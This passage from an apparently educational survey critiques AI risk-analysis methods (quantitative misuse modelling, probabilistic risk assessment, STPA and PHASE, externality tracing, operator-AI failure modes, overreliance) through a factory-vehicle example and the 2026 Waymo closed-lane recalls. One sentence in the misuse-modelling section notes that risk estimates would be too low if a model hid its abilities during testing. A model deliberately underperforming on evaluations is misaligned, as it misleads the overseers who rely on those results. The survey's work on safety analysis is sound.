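Analysts ask experts to estimate quantities that have no test data. The most detailed recent attempt to do this for AI is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI. It covers the misuse of general-purpose models, mainly for cyberattacks, so its numbers do not apply to a factory vehicle, but its techniques could.

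Murray and colleagues split the risk of an attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They break the probability of success down by the steps of the attack. They first estimate every quantity for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links a model's test results to an amount of harm.

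The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The group discusses the answers, and everyone may then revise theirs. The analysts fit a distribution to each answer. For quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of attacks, they use one with the mean

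(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the ends of the distribution and m is its most likely value. With ends at 10 and 90 and a most likely value of 20, the mean is 30.

A Monte Carlo simulation then runs these distributions through a Bayesian network. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so conflicting views remain visible in the result. An FMEA team that averages ratings of 2 and 6 into a 4 loses this information. A manufacturer could apply the same procedure to its shift managers' estimates of how often people step out from behind pallets.

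The procedure takes experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' estimates for two benchmarks that measure similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts' answers also closely followed those of one of two human groups. This is evidence that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate, since a biased estimator can also be consistent.

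Murray and colleagues also tested whether a human reviewer would notice wrong probabilities. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one reviewer and shows only that he could recognise deliberately falsified estimates.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values, not variation between attacks, so the method probably underestimates total risk if a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. It also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. Every estimate assumes that the benchmark results reflect what the model can do. If testers have failed to bring out its full abilities,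 or the model has hidden them, all the risk estimates will be too low.

### Orders of magnitude instead of exact figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for less precision and try to cover more kinds of harm. Probabilistic risk assessment is established in nuclear power and spaceflight. It combines models of accident sequences with estimates of likelihood and severity. Nuclear analysts, for example, use it to estimate the probability of event sequences that could damage a reactor core. The adapted version is meant for general-purpose AI systems and comes with a spreadsheet that guides the assessor.

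The assessor works through a list of a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, the assessor describes a chain of events that could lead to harm and estimates its probability in steps, for example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands, which run from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several people do the assessment, they first estimate separately and then compare their reasons. If they still disagree, they use the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk.

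The bands make it easier to answer, but they don't remove the uncertainty. If each of three steps has a probability between one in 100 and one in ten, their product lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. Choosing the highest estimate also means that two teams of different sizes could give the same system different risk levels, because a large team is more likely than a small one to include a pessimist.

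The summary report likewise shows the highest risk level in each category, not the sum. Ten separate scenarios that each have a probability of one in 1,000 together have a probability of about one in 100, but the summary would show the same level as for one scenario. The spreadsheet counts the scenarios in a separate table, so a careful reader can notice this.

Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish hazards of incompetence, where a system fails to do what people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something harmful. A vehicle that fails to detect a person is an example of incompetence. If someone uses a model to plan an attack and the plan works, every output may have been correct, so even an accurate estimate of how often outputs are wrong would not include this harm.

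### Uncertainty without a number

Khlaaf's objection to failure rates also applies to these estimates, especially for new kinds of failure. Glare recurs, so a team can count how often it happens. But if the factory buys a new kind of pallet truck next year, with a shape that is new to the detector, the team will have no record from which to estimate how often the detector will misclassify the truck's driver as cargo.

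A standard way to account for unlisted causes in a Bayesian network is a leak term, a small probability that the event occurs even if none of the causes in the diagram is present. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have included every route to success, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity, which treats all other routes as impossible. For the factory vehicle, the team could add a leak of 0.001, but that is about five times the miss rate it had calculated from glare and the other listed causes, so the total would depend mainly on a made-up figure.

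Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates because such estimates can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the analysts have to review it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. Numbers also show where experts disagree. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a rough estimate covering many risks is more useful than a precise one covering the wrong risk. Both arguments are good reasons to write estimates down, but they don't justify trusting an estimate that nobody has yet been able to check.

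For a function like detecting people, trials can settle part of the dispute. If the detector misses nobody in 30,000 representative encounters, the team can put an upper bound on the rate of misses from all causes present in the trials, including unlisted ones, and therefore on the leak term. That bound does not cover the new pallet truck, because it was absent from the trials. For that, the team needs a safeguard that works whatever the cause of the miss, such as the speed limiter in the motor controller, and a rule that keeps the vehicle out of the area until someone has tested it with the new truck.

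## STPA: finding hazards in control and feedback when nothing has failed

A factory vehicle can injure someone even if its detector and planner both work as designed. Suppose the detector reports everyone in its view, and the planner slows the vehicle to 0.5 metres per second whenever the detector reports a person within three metres. If a worker crouches behind a pallet, the detector stops reporting them and the planner speeds the vehicle up to 1.5 metres per second. The vehicle then needs 1.1 metres to stop instead of 12.5 centimetres, so it may hit the worker if they step back out. Neither part made an error, so their error rates would not reveal this danger.

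Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards that can arise when nothing has failed. It rests on a theory of accidents that the engineer Nancy Leveson published in 2004. Leveson attributed accidents to inadequate control, whereas older methods traced them to chains of broken parts and human errors. In her theory, people, software and organisations all act as controllers, and accidents happen when they do not keep a system within safe limits. She and John Thomas published a handbook for the method in 2018.

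### The four steps

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, summarise the handbook's procedure. The team first lists possible losses of things that somebody values, and the hazards that could lead to those losses. It also sets a system boundary around what the people involved can control. For example, a company repairing a steep roof can put a fence around that roof but not around the neighbour's.

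For the factory vehicle, one loss is an injury to a worker, and one hazard is that the vehicle exceeds 0.5 metres per second within three metres of a person. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) explains that the team then inverts each hazard into a constraint. Here, the vehicle must never exceed that speed within three metres of a person, whether or not the detector has reported anyone.

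In the second step, the team draws the control structure. This is a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top, commands running down and feedback running up. For the factory, it might contain these loops:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI function | Speed and steering commands to the motor controller | Camera images, LiDAR, wheel speed |
| Remote operator | Override and stop | Video from the vehicle |
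| Factory manager | Floor markings, working rules | Incident reports |
| Developers | New versions of the model | Logs and test results |

Each controller has a control algorithm, which is its rule for choosing an action, and a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. When the worker crouched behind the pallet, the planner's control algorithm was sensible, but its process model didn't include the worker.

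The third step is to go through every command and look for unsafe control actions. There are four types, shown here for the AI function's "slow down" command:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI function does not command a slowdown when the vehicle enters a walkway |
| Given wrongly | It commands a slowdown while the vehicle is crossing in front of a forklift, which keeps the vehicle in the forklift's path |
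| Wrong time or order | It commands the slowdown only after the vehicle has turned into an aisle where people work |
| Wrong duration | It ends the slowdown while a worker behind a pallet is still within three metres |

A HAZOP team could reach some of these entries with guide words such as *no* and *late*, but an STPA entry must also include the context and the resulting hazard. Slowing down, for example, is usually safe and is dangerous here only because of the forklift. The speed limiter that protects people in the other rows would not help, since it can only make the vehicle slower.

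### From a missing command to a repainted floor

In the last step, the team looks for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe control action. To explain why the vehicle did not slow down in the walkway, the team checks each part of the control loop. The motor controller would have carried out a command to slow down if it had received one. The camera image is accurate and shows yellow lines. The rule to drive at full speed in storage areas and slowly in walkways is reasonable.

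The mistake is in the process model. The factory has repainted its lanes, as in the earlier example of drift, but the AI function still takes yellow lines to mean storage. The team looks for feedback that could have corrected the model and finds none. The manager who ordered the new paint had no procedure for informing the developers, and the developers' logs contained only normal-looking images. A rule could supply the missing information, though a better camera could not. For example, the manager could close an aisle to the vehicle before anyone repaints it, and reopen it once the developers have tested the vehicle there.

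A real collision resembles the wrong-duration row. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after one of its cars followed an officer's directions at an intersection and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the software dropped the instruction once the officer was out of sight, it had the same flaw as the planner that stopped accounting for the crouching worker.

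### PHASE: the method applied to AI development

Researchers had been trying STPA on AI functions for some years before anyone wrote a general guide. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Yi Qi, who also led the HILLS work, and colleagues surveyed 31 such papers. They found that the papers neither extended the control loops to the model's development nor examined its individual layers. Their own version, DeepSTPA, does both, and they tried it on an automatic emergency braking system. The development loops are the more useful addition, because analysing individual layers runs into the same difficulty as the lowest level of HILLS.

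Rismani and colleagues asked how much of STPA has to change for AI systems. They expected trouble from three traits: models are opaque, nobody knows exactly what they can do, and their outputs can be complex. They ran the method on three systems:

| System | Kind of model | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies (Netherlands) | Linear regression, a weighted sum of measurements | A clinician |
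| Insulin dosing for an artificial pancreas (Canada) | Reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error | The pump, with no person in between |
| Pictures for planning a video | Generative models, based on transformers or diffusion, that turn text into images | An artist |

For the image generators, the lead researcher held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The other two analyses relied on publications and on meetings with developers or researchers. The result is a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), intended for people with no training in system safety.

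STPA's four steps needed few changes. The largest was expanding the list of losses beyond death and damage to include privacy, a physician's reputation and, for the artists, creativity. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting from published lists of AI harms, because people agree less about what counts as harm from an AI system than about what counts as a plane crash.

Because models are opaque and developers do not control what they learn, the analysts drew boundaries around data collection, model development and use rather than around a model's interior. They made nine control diagrams. When a model's capabilities change, analysts record the change in the matching part of the diagram. If retraining alters a model's internal representation, for example, they update its process model and repeat the analysis.

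Many of the unsafe control actions came from people. The team preparing the sepsis data could include a variable that reflects a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. The model might then score well in tests by repeating what clinicians already suspected, which is no use as an early warning. In the image system, developers might receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before launch. In a common scenario, feedback was missing between the people who collected a dataset and the people who later trained a model on it.

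Drawing the diagram also raised the question of whether clinicians may ignore the sepsis alert. The alert is feedback if they may, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the alert is a command and the software sits above the clinician in the diagram. A false alarm from the same model is more dangerous when clinicians must follow it.

The case studies show that STPA's vocabulary fits three very different AI systems, but they are weaker evidence that it finds hazards other methods miss. The same researchers carried out the analyses and judged their value, no other team analysed the same systems for comparison, and only four graduate students tested a draft of the guideline.

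### Designing controllers for a system that has few

STPA normally starts from a control structure that has at least been designed. Hong and colleagues point out that many everyday AI products have almost no control structure, and propose using the list of hazards to design one. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. It passes a user's request to a database and writes a reply, with hardly any safeguards beyond its instructions.

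They used the language model GPT-4o to suggest entries at each step, and people chose among them. GPT-4o helped them list 20 stakeholder groups, including local businesses, and 145 losses. From these they derived 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One hazard was that the chatbot recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. They say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without the method.

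For each hazard, Hong and colleagues looked for controllers that would prevent it, make it less likely, reduce the chance that it causes a loss, or limit the loss. For the worker behind the pallet, these could be a planner that stays slow until it has passed the pallet, an overhead camera that shows the space behind it, a warning sound, and a soft bumper. They then applied the last two steps of STPA to their own design. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot and noticed that nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly or keep responding after too many alerts.

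This second pass is the best part of the proposal, because a new safeguard is also a controller and can have unsafe actions of its own. The hazard list is less convincing. One entry is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing remedy rather than a condition that harms anyone. This wording steers the team towards one solution before it has identified the danger. The paper is a position paper with one worked example, and it does not measure how many of the suggested hazards were real or how many the language model missed.

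### The Waymo freeway closures

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and these events are a useful test of what information each method would have needed to identify the hazard. Waymo described the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted in July to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and Rivers report on a second filing in November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the statements of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

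| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June | Waymo updates the software and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
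| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes. Waymo issues another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Waymo said the autumn events caused no collisions or injuries. By the end of November, it had taken its cars off freeways nationwide and was still working on a permanent remedy.

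The July filing gives two possible causes for the cars' behaviour in May. The software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which in STPA is a flaw in the control algorithm. It may also, or instead, have failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a flaw in the process model. Neither cause involves a worn or broken part, and Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled systems had the defect. Wilkins quotes a description of cars in the autumn events "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

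Each method could have produced an entry for this hazard:

| Method | Possible entry | What the team had to know first |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | The car drives in a lane *other than* an open one | The design intent includes staying out of closed lanes |
| FMEA | The function "recognise closures" gives no output | Recognising closures is a function with its own row |
| FTA | Top event: the car enters a closed lane. Cause: it does not recognise the closure, or it ranks another hazard higher | Entering a closed lane is an event worth a tree |
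| STPA | The car changes into a closed lane to avoid another hazard | A manoeuvre that avoids one hazard can create another |

All four entries are easy to write in hindsight. Before April, a team would have had to think of closed lanes among hundreds of other things that happen on a freeway, and the table is no evidence that any team would have. It does show where each method could go wrong. An FMEA row for "avoid hazards" might record a success when the car swerves around a stopped lorry, even if it drives through a row of cones to do so. An STPA team has to write down the context of each manoeuvre, so it is more likely to notice the cones, but only if somebody thinks of construction as a context.

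An analyst using STPA would also ask how the car gets information about lane closures. Signs and cones are in effect commands from the road crew, and the car receives them only if its sensors detect them and its software interprets them correctly. Crews plan many closures in advance, so the company could get the same information another way. Waymo's remedy in June included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better, as well as software that slows the car when it may be in one.

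Waymo itself had reported this hazard in July, so by November the hazard was known and the remaining task was to find out whether the fixes worked. A larger control diagram helps with this by including the Waymo committee that restricts freeway driving. An unsafe action by the committee would be to let cars back onto freeways, or keep them there, before there is good evidence that they avoid closures.

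Time without an incident is weak evidence of this kind. There were eight incidents in the 37 days up to 6 November, or about one every four or five days. If the update on 6 November had changed nothing and incidents came at random, the chance of having none in the next two days would still be 65%. Waymo may have had better evidence from simulations or test tracks. But three cars entered the Burlingame closure on the third day, and the DMV justified its ban by citing incursions that kept happening despite corrective action.

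### Probabilities, boundaries and long lists

STPA gives no probabilities, so it does not show which scenario to deal with first. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Suppose the factory vehicle passes 20 pallets per trip and slows from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second for three metres at each pallet, to protect anyone crouching behind it. This adds four seconds per pallet, or 80 seconds per trip. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often workers are behind pallets, which the STPA worksheet does not record.

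One reply, in line with Khlaaf's objection to failure rates, is that designers can use a constraint to decide what to change even if nobody knows how often the problem occurs. This is persuasive when the change is cheap, but before an expensive change the team can use the scenario to plan a measurement, such as counting hidden workers for a month. They can then use the result in a fault tree or a weighted sum to quantify the events that STPA identified.

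The result also depends on the analyst's choice of boundary. The repainted floor looks like a perception problem if the boundary contains only the vehicle, but becomes a communication problem that is easy to solve once the manager is included. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the outcome, and call for industry standards on what a good analysis contains. A diagram at least lets a reviewer see whom the team left out. But it can represent relationships only as control and feedback, so it is poorly suited to joint decisions and has no obvious place for a visitor who neither commands the vehicle nor reports on it.

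The lists also grow quickly. Hong and colleagues report 10 to 15 designs per hazard, so even a simple product like the hiking chatbot, with its 50 merged hazards, would give a team 500 to 750 proposals to review. They explored controllers for only three of the hazards. They say a language model can cover all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but people still have to judge the entries, and a longer list makes it easier to overlook a serious one.

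The hardest case for STPA is a single model that turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands, like the "black box" in Chambers's vehicle. Touzet and colleagues note that advanced AI models are not made of parts that people designed and can interpret separately, so a control diagram would show such a model as one box. If the vehicle drove into a walkway, the team could not easily tell whether the model had mistaken the floor for storage or had recognised the walkway and not slowed down. Correcting these two mistakes would require different training data.

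Most of STPA still applies when the model is a black box. The unsafe control actions concern the model's commands, and the team can analyse the sensors, the speed limiter, the operator and the developers as before. PHASE takes this approach. Designers can also add some structure by having the model output the type of floor it has detected, so that a simple program can compare it with a map and stop the vehicle if they disagree. But this floor type is also a model output, and the steering might not depend on it.

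## Tracing effects from an AI system to the people it affects

STPA includes people mainly as controllers, but an AI system can also harm people who control nothing, even while it works as intended. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) compared injuries in warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, were 40% less common with robots, but sprains, strains and other non-severe injuries were 77% more common. They attribute the increase to a faster pace and less varied tasks. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that some Amazon employees who worked beside robots said in online posts that they had to pick items two to three times as fast as colleagues elsewhere.

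An FMEA of such a robot would list the ways it could drop its load or block an aisle, but would miss the strain that fast deliveries put on the person who unloads it. Delivering goods quickly is the robot's function, so it would not be listed as a failure, and the worksheet has no row for the person because they are not part of the robot.

In economics, an externality is a cost that one party causes and another bears. In *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies*, Iden, Zwarg and Abdou (2025) propose a systematic search for externalities, which they think people have often overlooked or deliberately hidden.

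### From life-cycle phases to countermeasures

The analyst first divides the system's life into phases. Iden and colleagues, for example, divide the life of the data centre behind an AI model into four: building the site, installing the equipment, operation (which includes collecting data and training models) and decommissioning. A product that uses the model needs its own analysis. For the factory vehicle, a team could use the more general phases that Iden and colleagues also mention: specification, design, implementation, operation, maintenance and decommissioning.

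In each phase, the analyst asks who makes the phase possible, what they contribute, and what intended and unintended effects this has. A list of roles helps with the first question: manufacturer, provider, user, workers and employees, regulator and certification body. People with none of these roles can still suffer harm, so the analyst also considers five degrees of involvement:

| Degree | Who it covers |
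|---|---|
| 1st | The main agent, who starts the activity |
| 2nd | Those who take part in it intentionally |
| 3rd | Those who encounter it by chance |
| nth | Those elsewhere, whom the main agent may not know exist |
| 0th | Nature, society and the economy |

A person's degree of involvement doesn't measure how much harm they suffer, and it depends on the activity. Someone who labels training images is the main agent while labelling, but has the nth degree of involvement when the vehicle makes a delivery.

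The analyst then looks for ways in which an effect could travel. Eight causal factors serve as prompts: resources, materials, energy, data, communication, transportation, employment and social interaction. The analyst combines them with paired modes, such as consumption and release, gathering and dissemination, demand and supply, improvement and impairment, or addition and removal. For each effect, the analyst records which entity it reaches and which property it damages, such as health or privacy, and then plans countermeasures. Every effect is also a starting point for another search. One of the examples that Iden and colleagues give concerns mining:

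| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Causal factor | Extraction of raw materials |
| Mode | Demand |
| Effect | Mines release dust, smoke, gas and other harmful substances |
| Entity | People who live nearby |
| Property | Human health |
| Description | The substances make people ill, and also harm them indirectly by damaging farming, forestry, fishing and tourism |

### Who bears the costs of the factory vehicle

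The next table is an illustration and does not come from Iden and colleagues. In this example, the factory vehicle detects everyone and never hits anything.

| Entity | Degree | Factor and mode | Effect | Property | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator, who sends out the vehicle | 1st | Communication, demand | Constant video and alerts from several vehicles cause fatigue | Health | Limit the number of vehicles per operator |
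| Loading staff | 2nd | Employment, demand | Deliveries come faster, so staff lift more per hour and strain their backs | Safe working conditions | Cap the delivery rate and rotate tasks |
| Visiting contractor | 3rd | Data, gathering | Cameras record the contractor without consent | Privacy | Delete recordings after a day |
| Data labeller abroad | nth | Employment, demand | The labeller outlines people in images for a few cents each | Fair working conditions | Guarantee an hourly wage in the contract |
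| Natural environment | 0th | Materials, release | Discarded batteries pollute the soil | Environmental integrity | Take back old batteries |

STPA's control diagram had no obvious place for a visitor like the contractor, whereas the third degree prompts the team to look for such people. The countermeasure of deleting recordings needs more thought, because it would also remove images that developers could use to investigate a missed detection.

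The labeller's row is the easiest to forget because the manufacturer may never learn who did the work. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) quotes a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. A representative of Kenyan labellers describes eyesight problems, back problems and anxiety from long hours. Scale AI, a large labelling company, replied that it pays at least the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. These accounts are a good reason for a manufacturer to ask how its own supplier treats people, though they don't show how that supplier behaves.

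The International Labour Organization's Convention No. 193, adopted in June 2026, may help. It covers pay, safety and management by algorithm in platform work. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), it is the first global treaty with binding standards for such work. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* counts online data annotation for AI as platform work. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so the manufacturer would still need its own contract terms.

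Repeating the search from the labeller's row can lead back to the factory. A labeller paid per image has a reason to hurry and may skip workers half hidden by pallets. A model trained on those labels may later miss the contractor behind a pallet. A team that treats pay as an ethical matter and missed detections as a technical one could easily overlook this connection.

### Keywords compared with guide words

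A HAZOP guide word turns an intended behaviour into a deviation. If the vehicle is meant to make 12 deliveries an hour, *more* prompts the team to consider 15. Combining *employment* with *demand* prompts the team to ask how 12 deliveries an hour affect the person who unloads them. *More* would not lead to this question, and neither would the guide words Chambers added, such as *misinterpretation* and *overconfidence*, because they describe errors by the vehicle.

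However, a search without a stated intent has no natural limit. Almost every combination produces some effect, since every system uses energy and creates work for somebody. Combining the ten modes in the five pairs with the eight factors gives 80 combinations, or 320 over four phases. If each effect leads to three more, a single starting point produces 243 effects in the fifth round alone.

Iden and colleagues give no rule for when to stop tracing effects. A team could stop wherever the manufacturer has no influence, but this would exclude many of the distant people the technique is supposed to reveal. A better rule might be to stop when the vehicle accounts for a negligible share of the effect. By that rule, a team would leave out copper demand, because one vehicle adds almost nothing to the world total, but would include the labelling contract, which exists only because of the vehicle.

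The technique also doesn't estimate likelihoods or rank the effects. In the published table, a change in the microclimate around a new building is listed no differently from illness near a mine. A team would have to add the number of people affected, the severity and the likelihood for each effect. Some of this could come from existing records, such as those of back injuries among loading staff before and after the vehicle arrived.

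There is little evidence for the technique. Iden and colleagues report no trial and no comparison with another method. Their six-page paper has three example rows, which they say show the method only in principle. One row starts from a building, which is not among the eight causal factors.

### Failure modes between an operator and an AI

The remote operator can suffer harm from the vehicle but can also prevent harm to others, so the team has to examine how the two work together. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose doing this during design. Their method has five steps:

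1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each of these points.
4. Reword the failure modes for the particular system.
5. Trace the causes and effects of each one through the diagram.

The person and the machine each repeat a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what they observe), deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds. The factory vehicle could complete its loop ten times a second, while the operator needs several seconds for one.

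Larwood and colleagues offer two "lenses" for finding failure modes. One concerns the person's intent: whether they use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it, which is called disuse. The other consists of six questions about the machine. Here they are for a "person nearby" alert on the operator's screen:

| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the alert right? |
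| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern, such as missing workers in dark overalls? |
| Variability | Does the same image always produce the same alert? |
| Stability | Can a tiny change in the image switch the alert on or off? |
| Uncertainty | Does the screen show how confident the vehicle is? |
| Robustness | In unusual light, do the alerts get worse gradually or fail suddenly? |

Their worked example is an invented assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023 in which a busy controller missed a chance for an aircraft with a fuel emergency to land sooner. In one failure mode, the controller cannot understand the recommendation in the time available. Tracing this failure backwards gives two possible causes: unusual input data, or a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. Tracing it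 forwards gives two opposite errors. The controller may learn to ignore the assistant (disuse) or follow its advice without understanding it (misuse).

A remedy for one error can therefore encourage the other. Training that persuades controllers to trust the assistant would reduce disuse but could increase misuse. Making the recommendation steadier and easier to read would help with both. For unstable outputs, Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. The vehicle's alert could turn on at once but turn off only after three seconds without a detection, so that it wouldn't flicker when a worker passed behind a pallet.

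The method is at an early stage. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for tracing effects, and their example does not describe a real system. Like the technique for affected people, the method produces no likelihoods.

### Overreliance

Misuse often takes the form of overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes this as accepting wrong outputs, or leaving decisions to a system that cannot make them well enough. The paper is about language models but builds on older automation research, which treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude. An operator who distrusts the vehicle but has no time to check it can therefore still rely on it too much.

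Ibrahim and colleagues group the causes into characteristics of the model, the design of the system around it, and the user. For the factory vehicle, these could be a detector that is confidently wrong, a screen that hides its uncertainty, and an operator who is tired. The risk depends on both parties:

P(uncaught miss) = P(vehicle misses a person) × P(operator does not step in, given a miss)

Suppose that the vehicle misses one person in 100 and the operator catches nine out of ten misses, which leaves one person in 1,000 in danger. The developers improve the detector until it misses only one person in 500. Because errors are now rare, the operator pays less attention and catches only four out of ten. The share of people in danger is now 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, a fifth higher than before, although the detector is five times better. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a team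 can't carry over an operator's success rate from an older version of the vehicle. The same applies to the fixed failure probability that Chambers assigns to the remote override.

Overreliance contributed to two fatal US crashes in 2024, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the automatic systems braked.

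In San Antonio, the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and the car's emergency braking could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle. Ford's driver-monitoring system did not prevent this, because a brief glance at the road reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The monitoring system could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The car's software also let it travel about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

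The three people who died were all drivers of other cars. In Iden and colleagues' terms, these drivers had the third degree of involvement because they met the automated cars by chance. An analysis limited to the automation and the driver using it would have left out the people killed when both failed.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over time and recognise phones in the driver's line of sight. A factory could go further and measure the operator's vigilance directly. It could occasionally insert a simulated missed person into the operator's video and use the share that the operator catches to estimate the second factor in the formula. The test would have to look real, and the operator should not be able to predict it.

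### A variable for socio-technical alignment

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, want the risk equation itself to reflect how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They start from a standard definition of risk as a set of accident scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*, and add a variable for socio-technical alignment (STA):

R = STA × {⟨s₁, f₁, c₁⟩, ⟨s₂, f₂, c₂⟩, …}

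STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

The *f* in the second line stands for an unspecified function. STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means good alignment reduces the risk, and a value above 1 means misalignment increases it. The technical component includes how clearly the system communicates its task and limits. The human component covers the operator's competence and trust, and the organisational component covers safety culture and training.

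Flehmig and colleagues present a case study on refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The study compares a basic design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its input data. In a conventional analysis, these additions reduce the risk because the AI misses fewer leaks. But they also give operators more information to interpret, and the monitor may contradict the AI or the operators' own judgement. Without clear explanations and new training, the additions could increase the risk.

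This is a useful warning, but the case study contains no measurements and no values for STA. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that it does not formally validate the variable, and that they have not settled how to weight the three components. With equal weights, scores of 0.6 for technology, 0.6 for organisation and 1.5 for an untrained operator would average 0.9, which counts as good alignment. This would contradict their requirement that all three components be aligned before STA can fall below 1. Using the worst score would give 1.5.

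The upper limit of 2 is also hard to justify. In the drift scenario that Chambers analysed, a sleeping operator would disable both the remote override and the stop button and make collisions 100 times as frequent, but STA could at most double the risk. STA may also count human factors twice, since Flehmig and colleagues accept that the likelihoods in the traditional equation can already include them.

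A more precise option is to include the operator's behaviour in the likelihood of each scenario, as in the formula for uncaught misses. Better training would then lower the risk only in scenarios where the operator can intervene. A single STA value applies to every scenario, so an untrained operator would also raise the calculated risk of a brake failure that no operator could prevent.

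## How trustworthiness properties depend on one another

Deleting the factory vehicle's recordings protects privacy but reduces safety somewhat. Privacy and safety are both trustworthiness properties, which are qualities an AI system needs for people to rely on it. They have a trustworthiness relationship because harm can pass from one to the other.

### Seven requirements for one vehicle

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Ladj and Boussif (2025), in *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, list them. The questions here are examples for the factory vehicle:

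| Requirement | Question for the factory vehicle |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can the remote operator stop it in time? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Does it detect people in glare? |
| Privacy and data governance | Who can watch the recordings or change the labels? |
| Transparency | Can an investigator find out why it did not brake? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does it detect wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot? |
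| Societal and environmental well-being | What happens to its old batteries? |
| Accountability | Who answers for an injury? |

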